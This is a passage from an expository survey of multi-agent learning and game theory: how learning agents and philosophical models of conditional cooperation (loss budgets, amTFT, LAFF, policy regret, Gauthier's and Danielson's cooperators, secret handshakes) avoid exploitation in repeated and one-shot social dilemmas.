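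The attacker in this work is a saboteur, so removing its gains from exploitation wouldn't deter it. *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries* (2022) proposed that researchers who train agents to cooperate with strangers should routinely plan for hostile ones. Later attacks need less access. Those in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) disrupt teams by making their members perceive the same situation differently. For example, in a combat game where agents win by all firing at the weakest enemy, each agent may pick a different target.

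## Learners designed to cooperate without being exploited

Most opponent-shaping agents train against agents similar to their future partner, and some read the partner's strategy directly. A learner that meets a stranger may be able to do neither. It must then rely on its own algorithm without knowing whether the stranger is a cooperator, an exploiter or another learner.

Powers and Shoham (2004), in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed three demands for an algorithm in this position:

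- Against a chosen class of opponents, its average payoff should approach that of a best response.
- Against any other opponent, its average payoff should at least approach its security level.
- Against a copy of itself, it should do nearly as well as the other two demands allow.

They also required the algorithm to reach these averages quickly. They gave an algorithm that does so when the target class is stationary opponents, which choose their moves with the same probabilities in every round.

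The choice of opponent class affects whether a learner cooperates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best response to any stationary opponent is to defect every time, which also guarantees the security level. If the class contains only stationary opponents, the learner has no reason to cooperate except the demand about copies. A partner that plays tit for tat falls outside this class, so the learner may earn 1 a round from it when it could have earned 3. Adding reactive partners to the class fixes this but makes the demands harder to meet together.

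### How the demands conflict

Suppose a learner tests whether its partner cooperates unconditionally by defecting in round 1 and cooperating in round 2. If the partner cooperates in round 2, the defection went unpunished, and the learner defects from then on. If the partner defects in round 2, the learner cooperates again in round 3. It then plays tit for tat if the partner cooperated in round 3 and defects forever if it didn't. The table compares this learner's total over 1,000 rounds with that of a tit-for-tat player, which never tests its partner.

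| Partner | Tit for tat | Learner that tests |
|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 3,000 | 4,998 |
| Tit for tat | 3,000 | 2,999 |
| Grim trigger | 3,000 | 1,002 |
| Always-defect | 999 | 998 |
| A copy of itself | 3,000 | 1,002 |

The test loses the learner almost no points against tit for tat and always-defect, but it makes grim trigger defect for the rest of the game. It also fails when two copies of the learner play each other. Both defect in round 1 and cooperate in round 2, so each classifies the other as an unconditional cooperator and defects for the remaining 998 rounds.

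The designer could fix the last problem by having the learner treat a defection in round 1 as a sign that its partner is a copy, since an unconditional cooperator would never defect. But an exploiter can also defect in round 1. To do well with copies, the learner has to risk some cooperation with partners that only look like copies, so it needs a limit on how much it can lose to them.

### A loss budget

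A learner can limit its losses to exploiters with a simple budget. After each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, it adds 1 minus its payoff to a running total, which measures how far it has fallen below its security level of 1 per round. Cooperating with a defector adds 1 to the total, and mutual cooperation subtracts 2. The learner cooperates until the total reaches the square root of the number of rounds, then defects for the rest of the game.

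Over 1,000 rounds, the budget is √1,000, or about 31.6 points. The last betrayal can take the total over the budget by at most 1 point, and after that the learner earns at least 1 point every round. So it loses at most about 33 points, or 0.033 a round, whatever its partner does.

| Rounds | Budget | Largest possible loss | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 11 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 32.6 | 0.033 |
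| 10,000 | 100 | 101 | 0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,001 | 0.001 |

Tit for tat never loses more than 1 point in this game, so the budget seems much larger than necessary. But the budget works in any game where the learner knows its security level and a strategy that guarantees it. The learner can run any algorithm, including one whose experiments lose many points, and switch to the safe strategy when the budget runs out.

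The budget protects the learner from disaster but not from unfair treatment. If a partner repeatedly cooperates for one round and then defects for two, the running total never rises above zero, and the learner cooperates throughout. The learner finishes with 1,002 points and the partner with 4,332.

The learner could instead count its shortfall from 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. Each betrayal then uses up 3 points, so the eleventh exhausts the budget. A constant defector earns 1,044 points against this rule, compared with the 3,000 it would have earned by cooperating. An exploiter that knows the rule can still betray the learner ten times, but it gains only 20 points by doing so. The stricter rule also leaves less room for accidents. A well-meaning partner that defects by mistake once every 50 rounds will exhaust the budget around round 550.

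### Exploiters that return under new names

Both budgets depend on the learner recognising a partner it has met before. If an exploiter can change its name freely, and the learner gives each new name a fresh budget of 31.6 points, the exploiter can defect for 32 rounds, leave, and come back as a stranger. If it keeps repeating this for 1,000 rounds, the learner earns nothing and falls 1,000 points below its security level, instead of 33.

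A single budget for all strangers would restore the bound, but one exploiter could use it up in 32 rounds. The learner would then defect against every honest stranger who came later.

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). They found that when names are free, a community can sustain cooperation by imposing "dues" on newcomers, who must accept bad treatment until they have earned trust. In the example, the learner could defect for a newcomer's first 22 rounds while requiring the newcomer to cooperate, and open the budget only afterwards. An exploiter that keeps changing its name would then earn 160 points every 54 rounds, or 2.96 a round, slightly less than it would get by staying and cooperating. However, each honest newcomer also gives up 66 points in its first 22 rounds. Friedman and Resnick suggested that a trusted authority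 could avoid much of this loss by issuing each person a single pseudonym that can't be replaced.

### Tit for tat in larger games

To play tit for tat, an agent has to know which moves count as cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the moves are labeled, but in a video game, cooperating or defecting can take hundreds of small actions. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) adapted tit for tat to such games in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, and called the result approximate Markov tit for tat (amTFT).

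An amTFT agent plays against itself to learn two policies, a cooperative one trained to maximise the sum of both players' scores and a defecting one trained to maximise each player's own score. When it meets a partner, it starts with the cooperative policy. Each time the partner departs from that policy, the agent simulates how the game would continue after the partner's actual move and after the cooperative move, and adds the difference in the partner's score to a running "debit." Once the debit passes a threshold, the agent switches to the defecting policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, and then cooperates again.

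Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that a fully informed partner does best by cooperating whenever the agent does, as long as the partner would always lose enough from the end of cooperation compared with the most it could gain from a single deviation. The proof assumes that the two defecting policies are in equilibrium, even when the players use them only for a while. It also assumes that any cooperative policy for one player works with any cooperative policy for the other.

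The agent loses points by forgiving a partner that keeps defecting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner gains 2 points by defecting and then loses 2 in each round of mutual defection, so a punishment that must take away 1.5 times the gain has to last two rounds. A constant defector averages 2.33 points a round against this rule, less than it would get by cooperating. But the agent offers cooperation again every third round and gets 0 each time, which puts it 334 points below its security level after 1,000 rounds. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that a defector can keep exploiting the agent forever in an endless game, and they suggest making each punishment harsher than the last. If punishments last 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, the agent loses only 9 points over 1,000 rounds, but a partner that defects by mistake several times will face very long punishments.

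In a version of the Coin Game, where players are tempted to take coins of the other player's colour, two amTFT agents scored 63 each. This was close to the 68 that unconditional cooperators scored with each other and far above the 2 that defectors scored. A partner scored 33 points more by cooperating with amTFT than by defecting against it, whereas with an unconditional cooperator it scored 41 points less by cooperating than by defecting. A version of grim trigger that treated any departure from its own cooperative policy as a defection scored 2 against itself, because it mistook harmless differences in play for defection. A new selfish learner trained against a fixed amTFT agent learned to cooperate.

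### Judging a partner by results

An amTFT agent has to see its partner's actions and run many simulations. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, offered a simpler rule for cases where the agent can't see what its partner does. The agent looks only at its own average payoff, and it cooperates while that average is above a threshold

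(1 − α) × (payoff from mutual cooperation) + α × (payoff from cooperating with a defector),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how lenient the agent is. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with α = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4.

Peysakhovich and Lerer proved two long-run guarantees for games in which average payoffs settle down regardless of the starting point. If the partner cooperates, both players end up with the payoff for mutual cooperation. If the partner holds the agent's average below the threshold, the partner earns no more than it would from mutual defection. The partner can get the agent to cooperate again by letting the agent's average recover, which they call "giving flowers to apologize."

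These guarantees still allow a partner to exploit the agent, as long as the agent's average payoff stays just above the threshold. With a threshold of 2.4, the partner can defect in almost one round out of five, averaging nearly 3.4 while the agent gets just over 2.4. The partner can also delay its defections. If it cooperates for 500 rounds, it can defect in each of the next 125 before the agent's average falls to 2.4. An optimizer can similarly use early rounds to mislead a learner that weighs all past rounds equally.

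The rule also offers no general protection against saboteurs, as Peysakhovich and Lerer point out. The agent falls back on an equilibrium policy, which does well when the partner also pursues its own payoff. That policy may not maximize the agent's worst-case payoff, so a partner willing to hurt itself may be able to push the agent below its security level.

In one experiment, two agents fished on opposite sides of a lake and couldn't see each other. Young fish were worth 1 point and mature fish were worth 3. The fish swam to the other side as they matured, so an agent cooperated by leaving young fish for the other to catch later. The conditional cooperators kept leaving young fish for partners that did the same, and soon stopped doing so for partners that didn't.

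Peysakhovich and Lerer also compared their rule with amTFT in a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. In the "risky" version, the opponent loses 20 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise, so the average loss is the same.

| Game and agent | Score against a copy | Loss from facing a defector | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
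|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, unconditional cooperator | 0 | 18.4 | −12.3 |
| Pong, payoff rule | 0 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Pong, amTFT | −1.6 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky Pong, unconditional cooperator | −0.7 | 23.6 | −12.8 |
| Risky Pong, payoff rule | −0.2 | 12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky Pong, amTFT | −3.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

The loss in the third column is measured against what a defector would have scored in the agent's place. In ordinary Pong, the payoff rule did about as well as amTFT with far less computation. In risky Pong, defectors exploited the payoff rule because a game of 1,000 time steps was too short for it to distinguish a defector from bad luck. An amTFT agent judges a partner's move by its average outcome, so luck matters much less.

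### An algorithm that refuses to follow a bully

Tit for tat and its descendants use a fixed definition of cooperation and don't search for better responses to unusual partners. DiGiovanni and Tewari designed LAFF (Lead and Follow Fairly) to adapt to several kinds of opponent without rewarding bullies.

LAFF's standard of fairness is the egalitarian solution, which maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over their security levels. In the researchers' version of Chicken, each driver gets 0.5 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.25, which is also the security level, and the other gets 1. In the egalitarian solution, a public coin toss decides who swerves each round, and both drivers average 0.625.

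The algorithm has a separate target for each kind of opponent.

| Opponent | Behaviour | LAFF's target |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded memory | Follows a fixed rule based on the last K rounds, and gives every move some chance | The payoff of a best response |
| Undemanding follower | Learns to best-respond once LAFF settles on a strategy | The most that LAFF can enforce |
| Fair-minded follower | Does the same, but only if it gets its egalitarian share | LAFF's egalitarian share |
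| Adversarial | Does anything, including responding to LAFF's plans | LAFF's security level |

LAFF tries the most ambitious targets first. It first learns a best response, then tries to lead the opponent on terms that favour itself, then offers the egalitarian terms, and finally plays its maximin strategy. Between these stages, it tries learning a best response again. It moves on only when its average payoff falls short of the current target by more than learning time and chance would explain. If its best response earns less than its fairness threshold, LAFF stops following and insists on the egalitarian terms. It does the same if an opponent takes more than its egalitarian share while LAFF plays maximin.

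DiGiovanni and Tewari proved that, with high probability, LAFF's total shortfall from the relevant target grows roughly as T^(2/3) over T rounds. For 200,000 rounds, T^(2/3) is about 3,400, or 0.017 per round, but the bound also includes constants that can be large. The guarantee does not cover bounded-memory opponents that hold LAFF below its fairness threshold, or adversarial opponents that would earn roughly their egalitarian share or more against its maximin strategy.

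LAFF has a different proven guarantee against exploitative opponents with bounded memory. It covers opponents that would hold LAFF clearly below its fairness threshold and earn more than their own egalitarian share if LAFF played maximin. If LAFF can enforce the egalitarian solution against such an opponent, then with high probability the opponent's long-run average payoff can't exceed its egalitarian share.

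In Chicken, this means that LAFF dares whenever the coin toss makes it LAFF's turn, even against a driver who always dares, so the two crash in half the rounds. LAFF's best response would be to swerve every time, which would give it 0.25 and the other driver 1. With the crashes, the other driver averages 0.5, less than the 0.625 she would get by taking turns. LAFF averages only 0.125, half its security level, for as long as she keeps daring. This violates Powers and Shoham's requirement that a learner approach its security level against every opponent. The threat of crashing won't deter a driver who can't change her strategy or who wants to hurt LAFF, so LAFF takes the loss without gaining her cooperation.

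DiGiovanni and Tewari tested LAFF and seven other algorithms in 11 games. The table shows some of the average payoffs. Q-learning learns to best-respond, as it did in Littman and Stone's experiments, and Bully acts as a leader and steers play towards outcomes that favour itself.

| First player and second player | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Bully and Q-learning | 0.91 | 0.63 |
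| Bully and LAFF | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Bully and Bully | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Q-learning and Q-learning | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| LAFF and LAFF | 0.77 | 0.74 |

By standing firm against Bully, LAFF got 0.14 less a round than Q-learning did, but it reduced Bully's payoff by 0.30. Among the eight algorithms, the best reply to LAFF was LAFF itself, so if two users both chose it, neither would have a reason to switch. Another algorithm, M-Qubed, came within 0.02 of LAFF's payoff in either role. Bully paired with Q-learning was also an equilibrium, but if each user hoped to be the bully in that pair, both would choose Bully and get less than half a point a round.

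In three of the 11 games, LAFF missed its targets against Q-learning and a forgiving version of tit for tat, and its shortfall kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds. DiGiovanni and Tewari thought the tests for switching between stages might be hard to tune or might need longer games. They also acknowledged that LAFF punishes some opponents that gain nothing from treating it badly, and that its fixed fairness threshold could prevent it from cooperating with agents that use a different but reasonable standard of fairness. LAFF also exploits undemanding followers, because it takes the most favourable terms it can enforce.

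### Partners that a learner can't tell apart in time

DiGiovanni and Tewari's guarantee covers only certain kinds of partner, and some restriction of this sort is unavoidable. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* proves that no learning algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with every adaptive partner in a repeated game, even if each partner would cooperate with some simple fixed strategy.

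The argument depends on how much the learner experiments. A learner that seldom tries anything new can face a partner that cooperates only after a move the learner rarely makes, while one that keeps experimenting can face a partner that permanently stops cooperating after an experiment.

In a small example with unforgiving partners, two players choose each day between a café and a library, and each gets 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. One possible partner goes to the café on the first day and keeps going there if the learner was there too. Otherwise, it chooses by tossing a coin every day from then on. The other possible partner does the same with the library. Always going to the right place would earn the learner 1 a day, but it has to make its first choice without knowing which partner it has. After a wrong choice, it can average only 0.5 a day, however much it learns. Even if it tosses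 a coin on the first day, its expected loss is about 250 points over 1,000 days.

The players in this example have no conflict of interest, and neither can gain by defecting. A single message before the first day would solve the problem, but a learner with only its own algorithm can't count on one. The partner's grudge also hurts both players equally. For this reason, the impossibility paper then discusses weaker goals that only require the learner to cooperate with partners that adapt rationally.

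DiGiovanni and Tewari avoid the problem by requiring that a bounded-memory opponent have some chance of playing each move in every situation. In a game with such an opponent, a grudge can't be permanent, because the opponent will eventually make a move that lets the players start over.

### Counting the partner's reactions

To say that a learner has failed with an unforgiving partner, we need a measure of what it could have earned by behaving differently from the start. Neither external regret nor swap regret provides one, because both keep the partner's past moves fixed. Policy regret asks what another strategy would have earned once the partner had reacted to it. If U(s) is the total payoff that strategy s would earn over the whole game, including the partner's reactions, then a learner's policy regret is

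max over s of U(s) − the learner's actual total,

where s ranges over some set of alternative strategies. The table shows both kinds of regret over 100 rounds against tit for tat, when the alternatives are always cooperating and always defecting.

| Learner | Total payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperates | 300 | 200 | 0 |

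Against tit for tat, external regret is lower for a defector than for a cooperator, because it is calculated as if the cooperator could have defected for 5 points a round while tit for tat kept cooperating. Policy regret is lower for the cooperator, because it takes tit for tat's retaliation into account.

In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) introduced Repeated Policy Regret, which extends policy regret by comparing the learner with strategies that react to the partner and change over time. They say earlier versions either let the learner's past actions matter for only a fixed number of rounds or compared the learner only with fixed actions. They asked when a learner can bring its average Repeated Policy Regret per round down to zero.

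They proved that it can't do so in general unless the alternative strategies change slowly and both the alternatives and the partner have imperfect memory. A short memory alone isn't enough, because players can store information in their own moves. Grim trigger, for example, only uses the moves from the previous round. It defects if either player defected in that round, so its own defection makes it defect again in the next.

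Liu and colleagues therefore require the influence of old events to fade. If two histories end with the same L rounds, the probability of any move after one history must be at least 1 − γ^(L+1) times its probability after the other, where γ is a constant below 1. If γ = 0.5 and the histories share their last nine rounds, earlier events can change a probability by only about 0.1%.

They then gave three ways of learning under such conditions. One achieves low regret under essentially the necessary conditions, but it relies on a subroutine that solves a hard optimisation problem and may be impractical. The second is efficient but minimises a weaker kind of regret, which only accounts for changing the strategy in one round at a time. With two players, its guarantee requires γ to be at most 1/8. A partner's chance of cooperating could then range from about 47% to 53%, depending on what the learner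 did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a reaction this weak never makes cooperation worthwhile.

The remaining algorithm allows the partner to react much more strongly. The partner may remember a fixed number of rounds and return cooperation most of the time, so long as it gives every move some minimum probability and changes its strategy slowly. A tit-for-tat player that occasionally makes random moves would qualify. The number of rounds needed to get the average regret per round below ε grows like Δ/ε⁴, where Δ measures how much the partner's strategy and the alternative strategy change over the game. Halving ε therefore takes 16 times as many rounds for the same Δ. After every round, the algorithm also uses the partner's probabilities for each move, which a learner that sees only the moves would have to estimate.

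Liu and colleagues show that when every player can minimise this kind of regret, the players can learn certain equilibria of the repeated game. In their experiments, this led to more cooperation and higher payoffs in games such as Stag Hunt, where cooperating is already a best response to a partner that cooperates.

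## Agents that copy one another's principles

The defences in the last section (tit for tat, the loss budget and LAFF) respond to bad treatment in later rounds, so they cannot work in a one-shot game. Cooperation can be worthwhile in such a game only if the partner's move depends on what kind of player it is facing, so each player has to learn something about the other before moving.

The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on this idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His "straightforward maximizer" always takes the action with the highest payoff for itself, so it defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. His "constrained maximizer" is a conditional cooperator, cooperating only with agents it expects to cooperate in return. Gauthier argued that a self-interested agent often does better by becoming a constrained maximizer.

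### When conditional cooperation pays

Gauthier's argument depends on how well people can read each other. He gives a player 1 for exploiting a cooperator, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Three more numbers describe the population:

- r is the share of conditional cooperators.
- p is the chance that two conditional cooperators who meet recognise each other and cooperate.
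- q is the chance that a defector who meets a conditional cooperator deceives and exploits it.

In all other meetings both players defect and get 1/3. A conditional cooperator meets another with probability r and gains an extra 1/3 if they recognise each other. It meets a defector with probability 1 − r and loses 1/3 if the defector deceives it. Its average payoff is therefore

1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3.

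A defector gains an extra 2/3 whenever it meets a conditional cooperator and deceives it, so it averages

1/3 + 2rq/3.

The first average is larger when rp is greater than (1 + r)q, which is the same as

p/q > 1 + 1/r.

*Morals by Agreement* gives this condition. If half the population cooperates conditionally, cooperators must recognise each other more than three times as often as defectors deceive them. With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), the same steps give p/q > 3/2 + 1/(2r).

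| Share of conditional cooperators | Required p/q, Gauthier's payoffs | Required p/q, payoffs of 5, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 6.5 |
| 25% | 5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3 | 2.5 |
| 75% | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| nearly 100% | 2 | 2 |

Conditional cooperation is therefore hard to start and easier to maintain. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.2, cooperators do better than defectors only when they make up more than half the population. If the defectors become slightly better at lying and q rises to 0.25, cooperators must make up more than 71%.

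Two cooperators work together only if each recognises the other, but a defector only has to fool one player. Suppose a cooperator accepts 80% of the cooperators it meets and 20% of the defectors. Then the chance that two cooperators accept each other, p, is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the chance that a cooperator accepts a defector, q, is 0.2, so the ratio p/q is 3.2. If cooperators are more cautious and accept 70% of cooperators and 10% of defectors, the ratio is 4.9. In a population that is half cooperators, this caution lowers the cooperators' average payoff from 0.407 to 0.398, because they miss some chances to cooperate with each other. But it lowers the defectors' average payoff more, from 0.400 to 0.367.

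One objection is that a player whom others have already accepted as a cooperator still earns more by defecting at the last moment. Gauthier replies that partners respond to a player's disposition, and that they can partly detect the different disposition of a player who would defect at the last moment. The strength of this reply depends on q. If defectors could imitate cooperators perfectly, p and q would be equal and the condition could never hold.

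### Danielson's players

In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Peter Danielson, another Canadian philosopher, turned such dispositions into computer programs. His "moral robots" did better than amoral competitors in a tournament of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. He wrote them in Prolog, a logic programming language, and enabled them to recognise each other's strategies before moving. A program's disposition is its code, so a player that can read the code its partner will actually run can rule out a last-minute change in that disposition.

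Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, compares the main players. An unconditional cooperator cooperates with everyone. Gauthier's conditional cooperator cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it. The reciprocal cooperator, which Danielson added, cooperates only with players who would defect if it defected. Philipps illustrates the difference between the last two with merchants. The conditional cooperator sells at a fair price to every customer, while the reciprocal cooperator sells at a fair price only to customers who bargain.

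The table gives the row player's payoff when the players can read each other perfectly.

| | Unconditional cooperator | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator | Defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **Defector** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The reciprocal cooperator does at least as well as the conditional cooperator against every partner, and it gets 2 points more against an unconditional cooperator. Danielson argued that a player has no rational grounds to pass up those points, since an unconditional cooperator will cooperate whatever the player does.

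### A moral monster?

Gauthier replied that the reciprocal cooperator was a "moral monster." It is an exploiter even by the most cautious definition of exploitation, because it pushes its target's payoff below the security level of 1.

Danielson's defence was that tolerating unconditional cooperators indirectly supports defectors, who exploit them. The payoffs in the table support this. In a population of unconditional cooperators, conditional cooperators and defectors, the defectors earn more than the conditional cooperators whenever unconditional cooperators outnumber conditional ones. Unconditional cooperators can also gradually increase in number unnoticed, because both kinds of cooperator earn 3 when there are no defectors. Reciprocal cooperators, by contrast, earn more than defectors in any mixture.

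| Player | Share | Average payoff if the middle group is conditional | Average payoff if the middle group is reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 40% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Middle group | 20% | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Defector | 40% | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Philipps compares this to a farmer who kills all the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes, an example he takes from Gauthier. He thinks the argument fails when applied to real people, because it would recommend getting rid of the careless to deprive swindlers of income. He writes that a legislature that followed such reasoning would have given up as a moral entity.

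Philipps also doubts that the reciprocal cooperator is always the more rational of the two. Bargaining takes time, and a readiness to exploit gives others a reason for distrust. He cites the sociologist Max Weber's account of American department stores, which offered everyone the lowest feasible price and did not haggle. Customers could rely on the price, and the practice was a commercial success, although Weber traced it to religious and moral motives. The table leaves out these drawbacks of bargaining and exploitation because its players read each other instantly and without effort.

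Danielson later used evolutionary simulations to study how different kinds of reciprocal agents compete. *Competition among cooperators* (Danielson, 2002) found that reciprocity was necessary for the best cooperative outcomes but didn't guarantee them. Some agents raced to the "moral high ground," others went through unstable cycles of changing preferences, and in some simulations hierarchies formed in which cooperators exploited other cooperators. This weakens the case for reciprocal cooperators as a cure for exploitation, since exploitation can continue after the defectors have gone. Danielson still put reciprocity first. Danielson's later encyclopedia article, also called *Artificial Morality*, reports that experiments and simulations in the field commonly give more importance to reciprocity and fairness and less to altruism, which can't solve common social dilemmas by itself.

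### Mutual assurance

Two reciprocal cooperators would each get 3 by cooperating, but they may never start. Each will cooperate only if the other's cooperation depends on its own, so each has to work out what the other will do before it can choose its own move. Philipps argues that neither can safely commit first, because the other would exploit an unconditional commitment.

Philipps uses levels of rules to explain the difficulty. At level zero there are two rules, cooperate and defect. A first-level rule responds to the partner's expected move, so there are four of them, including Gauthier's. A second-level rule responds to the partner's first-level rule, so there are 16, including Danielson's. At the third level there are 65,536, one of which defects only against Danielson's reciprocal cooperator. A player can often get a definite answer by reasoning one level above its partner. When both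 reason at the same level, the rules are more likely to leave the outcome undetermined.

Two of Gauthier's players face a milder form of the problem. The rule "cooperate if the other cooperates, and otherwise defect" allows them both to cooperate, but also allows them both to defect. Neither wants to exploit the other, so they lack only mutual assurance, or good grounds for each to expect cooperation in return. Goodwill on both sides is not enough to provide it. Alice may be willing to return Bob's cooperation and may even know that he is willing to return hers, but if Bob doubts her, he will defect, and if she knows that he doubts her, she will defect too.

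Unlike a security level, mutual assurance requires more than one agent. In the assurance game described earlier, players who trust each other have no reason to defect. Danielson's encyclopedia article mentions work by the sociologist Peter Kollock in which people come to cooperate by seeing a social dilemma as an assurance game. In Chicken, a player instead gets its way by threatening to dare, and if both players make their moves depend on the other's, the result is again a stalemate. Philipps remarks that promises work best in the Prisoner's Dilemma and threats in Chicken.

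For two players who follow the same rule and find that it doesn't settle what to do, Philipps suggests a default of cooperating. Danielson had already proposed a more restricted version. Such a default requires the players to know that their rules are the same. (Later researchers found ways for programs to cooperate by proving facts about each other's code.)

### What a copier exposes itself to

If an unconditional cooperator learns to cooperate conditionally, defectors can no longer exploit it, and it can learn this without being exploited first. A defector that adopts the conditional rule can get 3 instead of 1 when it plays other conditional cooperators. Danielson's book therefore promotes communicating, testing and copying principles, which are general rules from which an agent derives its actions towards others. The book has a chapter on "flexible players," followed by one on information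 and its costs.

Copying also gives an exploiter a new opportunity. The examples and tests in the rest of this discussion of copying are reconstructed from the payoffs above and are not Danielson's.

A partner may display a principle it doesn't follow. Suppose a defector meets a player that claims to be a conditional cooperator, and the defector believes the claim and adopts the same rule. If the claim is true, the copier gets 3 instead of 1. If it is false, the copier gets 0 instead of 1, and the partner gets 5. Copying raises the defector's expected payoff if the claim is true more than one time in three, so an exploiter can prosper as long as most players making the claim are honest. The copier can protect itself by testing the partner's rule on some imagined opponents, including a defector and an unconditional cooperator, and checking whether the responses match the claim. This works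 only if the partner uses the same rule in the game.

A partner may instead teach a principle that it doesn't claim to follow. A reciprocal cooperator gets a payoff of 3 from a player that shares its principle but 5 from one that always cooperates, so it gains by recommending that everyone else always cooperate. The obvious safeguard is to copy only principles that the teacher follows.

Some principles pass that test and still favour the teacher. In Chicken, two drivers can avoid crashes if the one coming from the north always dares and the other swerves. The teacher follows this rule, but she happens to come from the north in nine meetings out of ten. She averages −0.1 and the copier −0.9, whereas each would average −0.5 if they took equal turns. Imagining the roles reversed doesn't reveal the problem, because the rule is the same for whichever driver comes from the north. The copier also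 has to consider how often it will be in each role.

The remaining danger is that the partner follows the principle when the copier adopts it and then switches. A copier that has learned to cooperate unconditionally will keep cooperating after the switch, but one that has learned to cooperate conditionally will stop if it checks its partner's current rule. It doesn't have to check every time. If it checks with probability x, a partner that has secretly switched to defection gets 5 when unchecked and 1 when checked, or 5 − 4x on average. Staying honest gets the partner 3, so unpredictable checks in slightly more than half of all meetings are enough to deter a partner that cares only about its payoff. But once partners have stopped cheating, checking only lowers the copier's payoff, so a copier that learns to maximize its own payoff will check less often, and switching will become profitable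 again.

### Mimics and the secret handshake

If checking a principle takes a lot of effort, cooperators might instead look for a sign that identifies other cooperators. Arthur Robson analysed this possibility in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), a paper known for the "secret handshake."

In a large population of defectors, everyone gets a payoff of 1. A few newcomers send a signal that has no prior meaning and doesn't lower their payoff. They cooperate with anyone who sends the same signal and defect against everyone else. If their share of the population is h, they average 1 + 2h, while the others still get 1. The newcomers therefore spread, however rare they are at first.

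Then a mimic appears, which gives the signal but defects. It earns 5 against a cooperator, where another cooperator would earn 3, and 1 against another mimic, where a cooperator would earn 0. Mimics therefore always earn more than the cooperators they imitate. Cooperators still earn more than the original defectors until mimics outnumber cooperators by more than two to one, and then cooperators earn the least. The population ends up defecting again, and the signal no longer identifies cooperators. A new signal could start the process over.

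The handshake is more durable in an assurance game, because a mimic who defects against a cooperator gets less than it would by cooperating. Players then need the signal only to coordinate on an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a signal is reliable only if a defector can't give it or would lose more than it gains by giving it.

### A norm that led its followers to exploiters

Even an agent that identifies its partners correctly can be exploited if its principle is badly designed. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, trained 16 agents at a time in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw how the others had last moved, chose a partner and played one round. Selfish agents learned from their payoffs, but most agents learned from a different reward that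 represented a moral outlook. Each population had eight agents of one of the nine types and one agent of each other type.

| Type | What the reward encourages |
|---|---|
| Selfish | A high payoff for itself |
| Utilitarian | A high total payoff for both players |
| Deontological | Not defecting against a partner who cooperated last time |
| Equality | Equal payoffs |
| Kindness | Cooperating with anyone |
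| Four antisocial types | The opposite of one of the four moral types |

Populations with a utilitarian or kind majority ended with about 70% cooperation. When deontological agents were the majority, they quickly learned to cooperate almost all the time, but the population stayed at about 60% cooperation. The deontological agents preferred partners from two of the antisocial types, which consistently defected against them. Deontological agents generally earned the lowest game payoffs of any type.

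Tennant and colleagues trace this to the reward. A deontological agent lost 5 points of reward for defecting against a cooperator and got zero in every other case. The agents moved at random 5% of the time, so even an agent that had learned to cooperate sometimes broke the norm by accident. It couldn't break the norm with a partner that had just defected. Choosing defectors was therefore the safest way to avoid the penalty, and the agent's reward didn't count the points it lost in the game.

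The norm covers only half of Gauthier's principle, because it penalises agents for betraying cooperators but gives them no reason to withhold cooperation from defectors. If an agent copied the principle from a successful conditional cooperator by recording only whom that cooperator refused to betray, it would miss this second half, which protects an agent from exploitation.

In the experiment, selfish agents mostly learned to defect, but they cooperated nearly 40% of the time when equality-minded agents were in the majority. The equality-minded agents never became full cooperators, because two players get equal payoffs whether they both defect or both cooperate.

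### Inferring a partner's principle from its conduct

A later model gives cooperators a way to recognise each other without handshakes or access to code. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator, which infers from another player's actions whether that player shares its own way of valuing others. It chooses the action that maximises

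own payoff + Σ (other player's payoff × belief that this player is also a Bayesian Reciprocator),

where the sum runs over all the other players. If it is certain that a partner shares its principle, it values the partner's payoff as much as its own. If it is certain that the partner doesn't, it ignores the partner's payoff.

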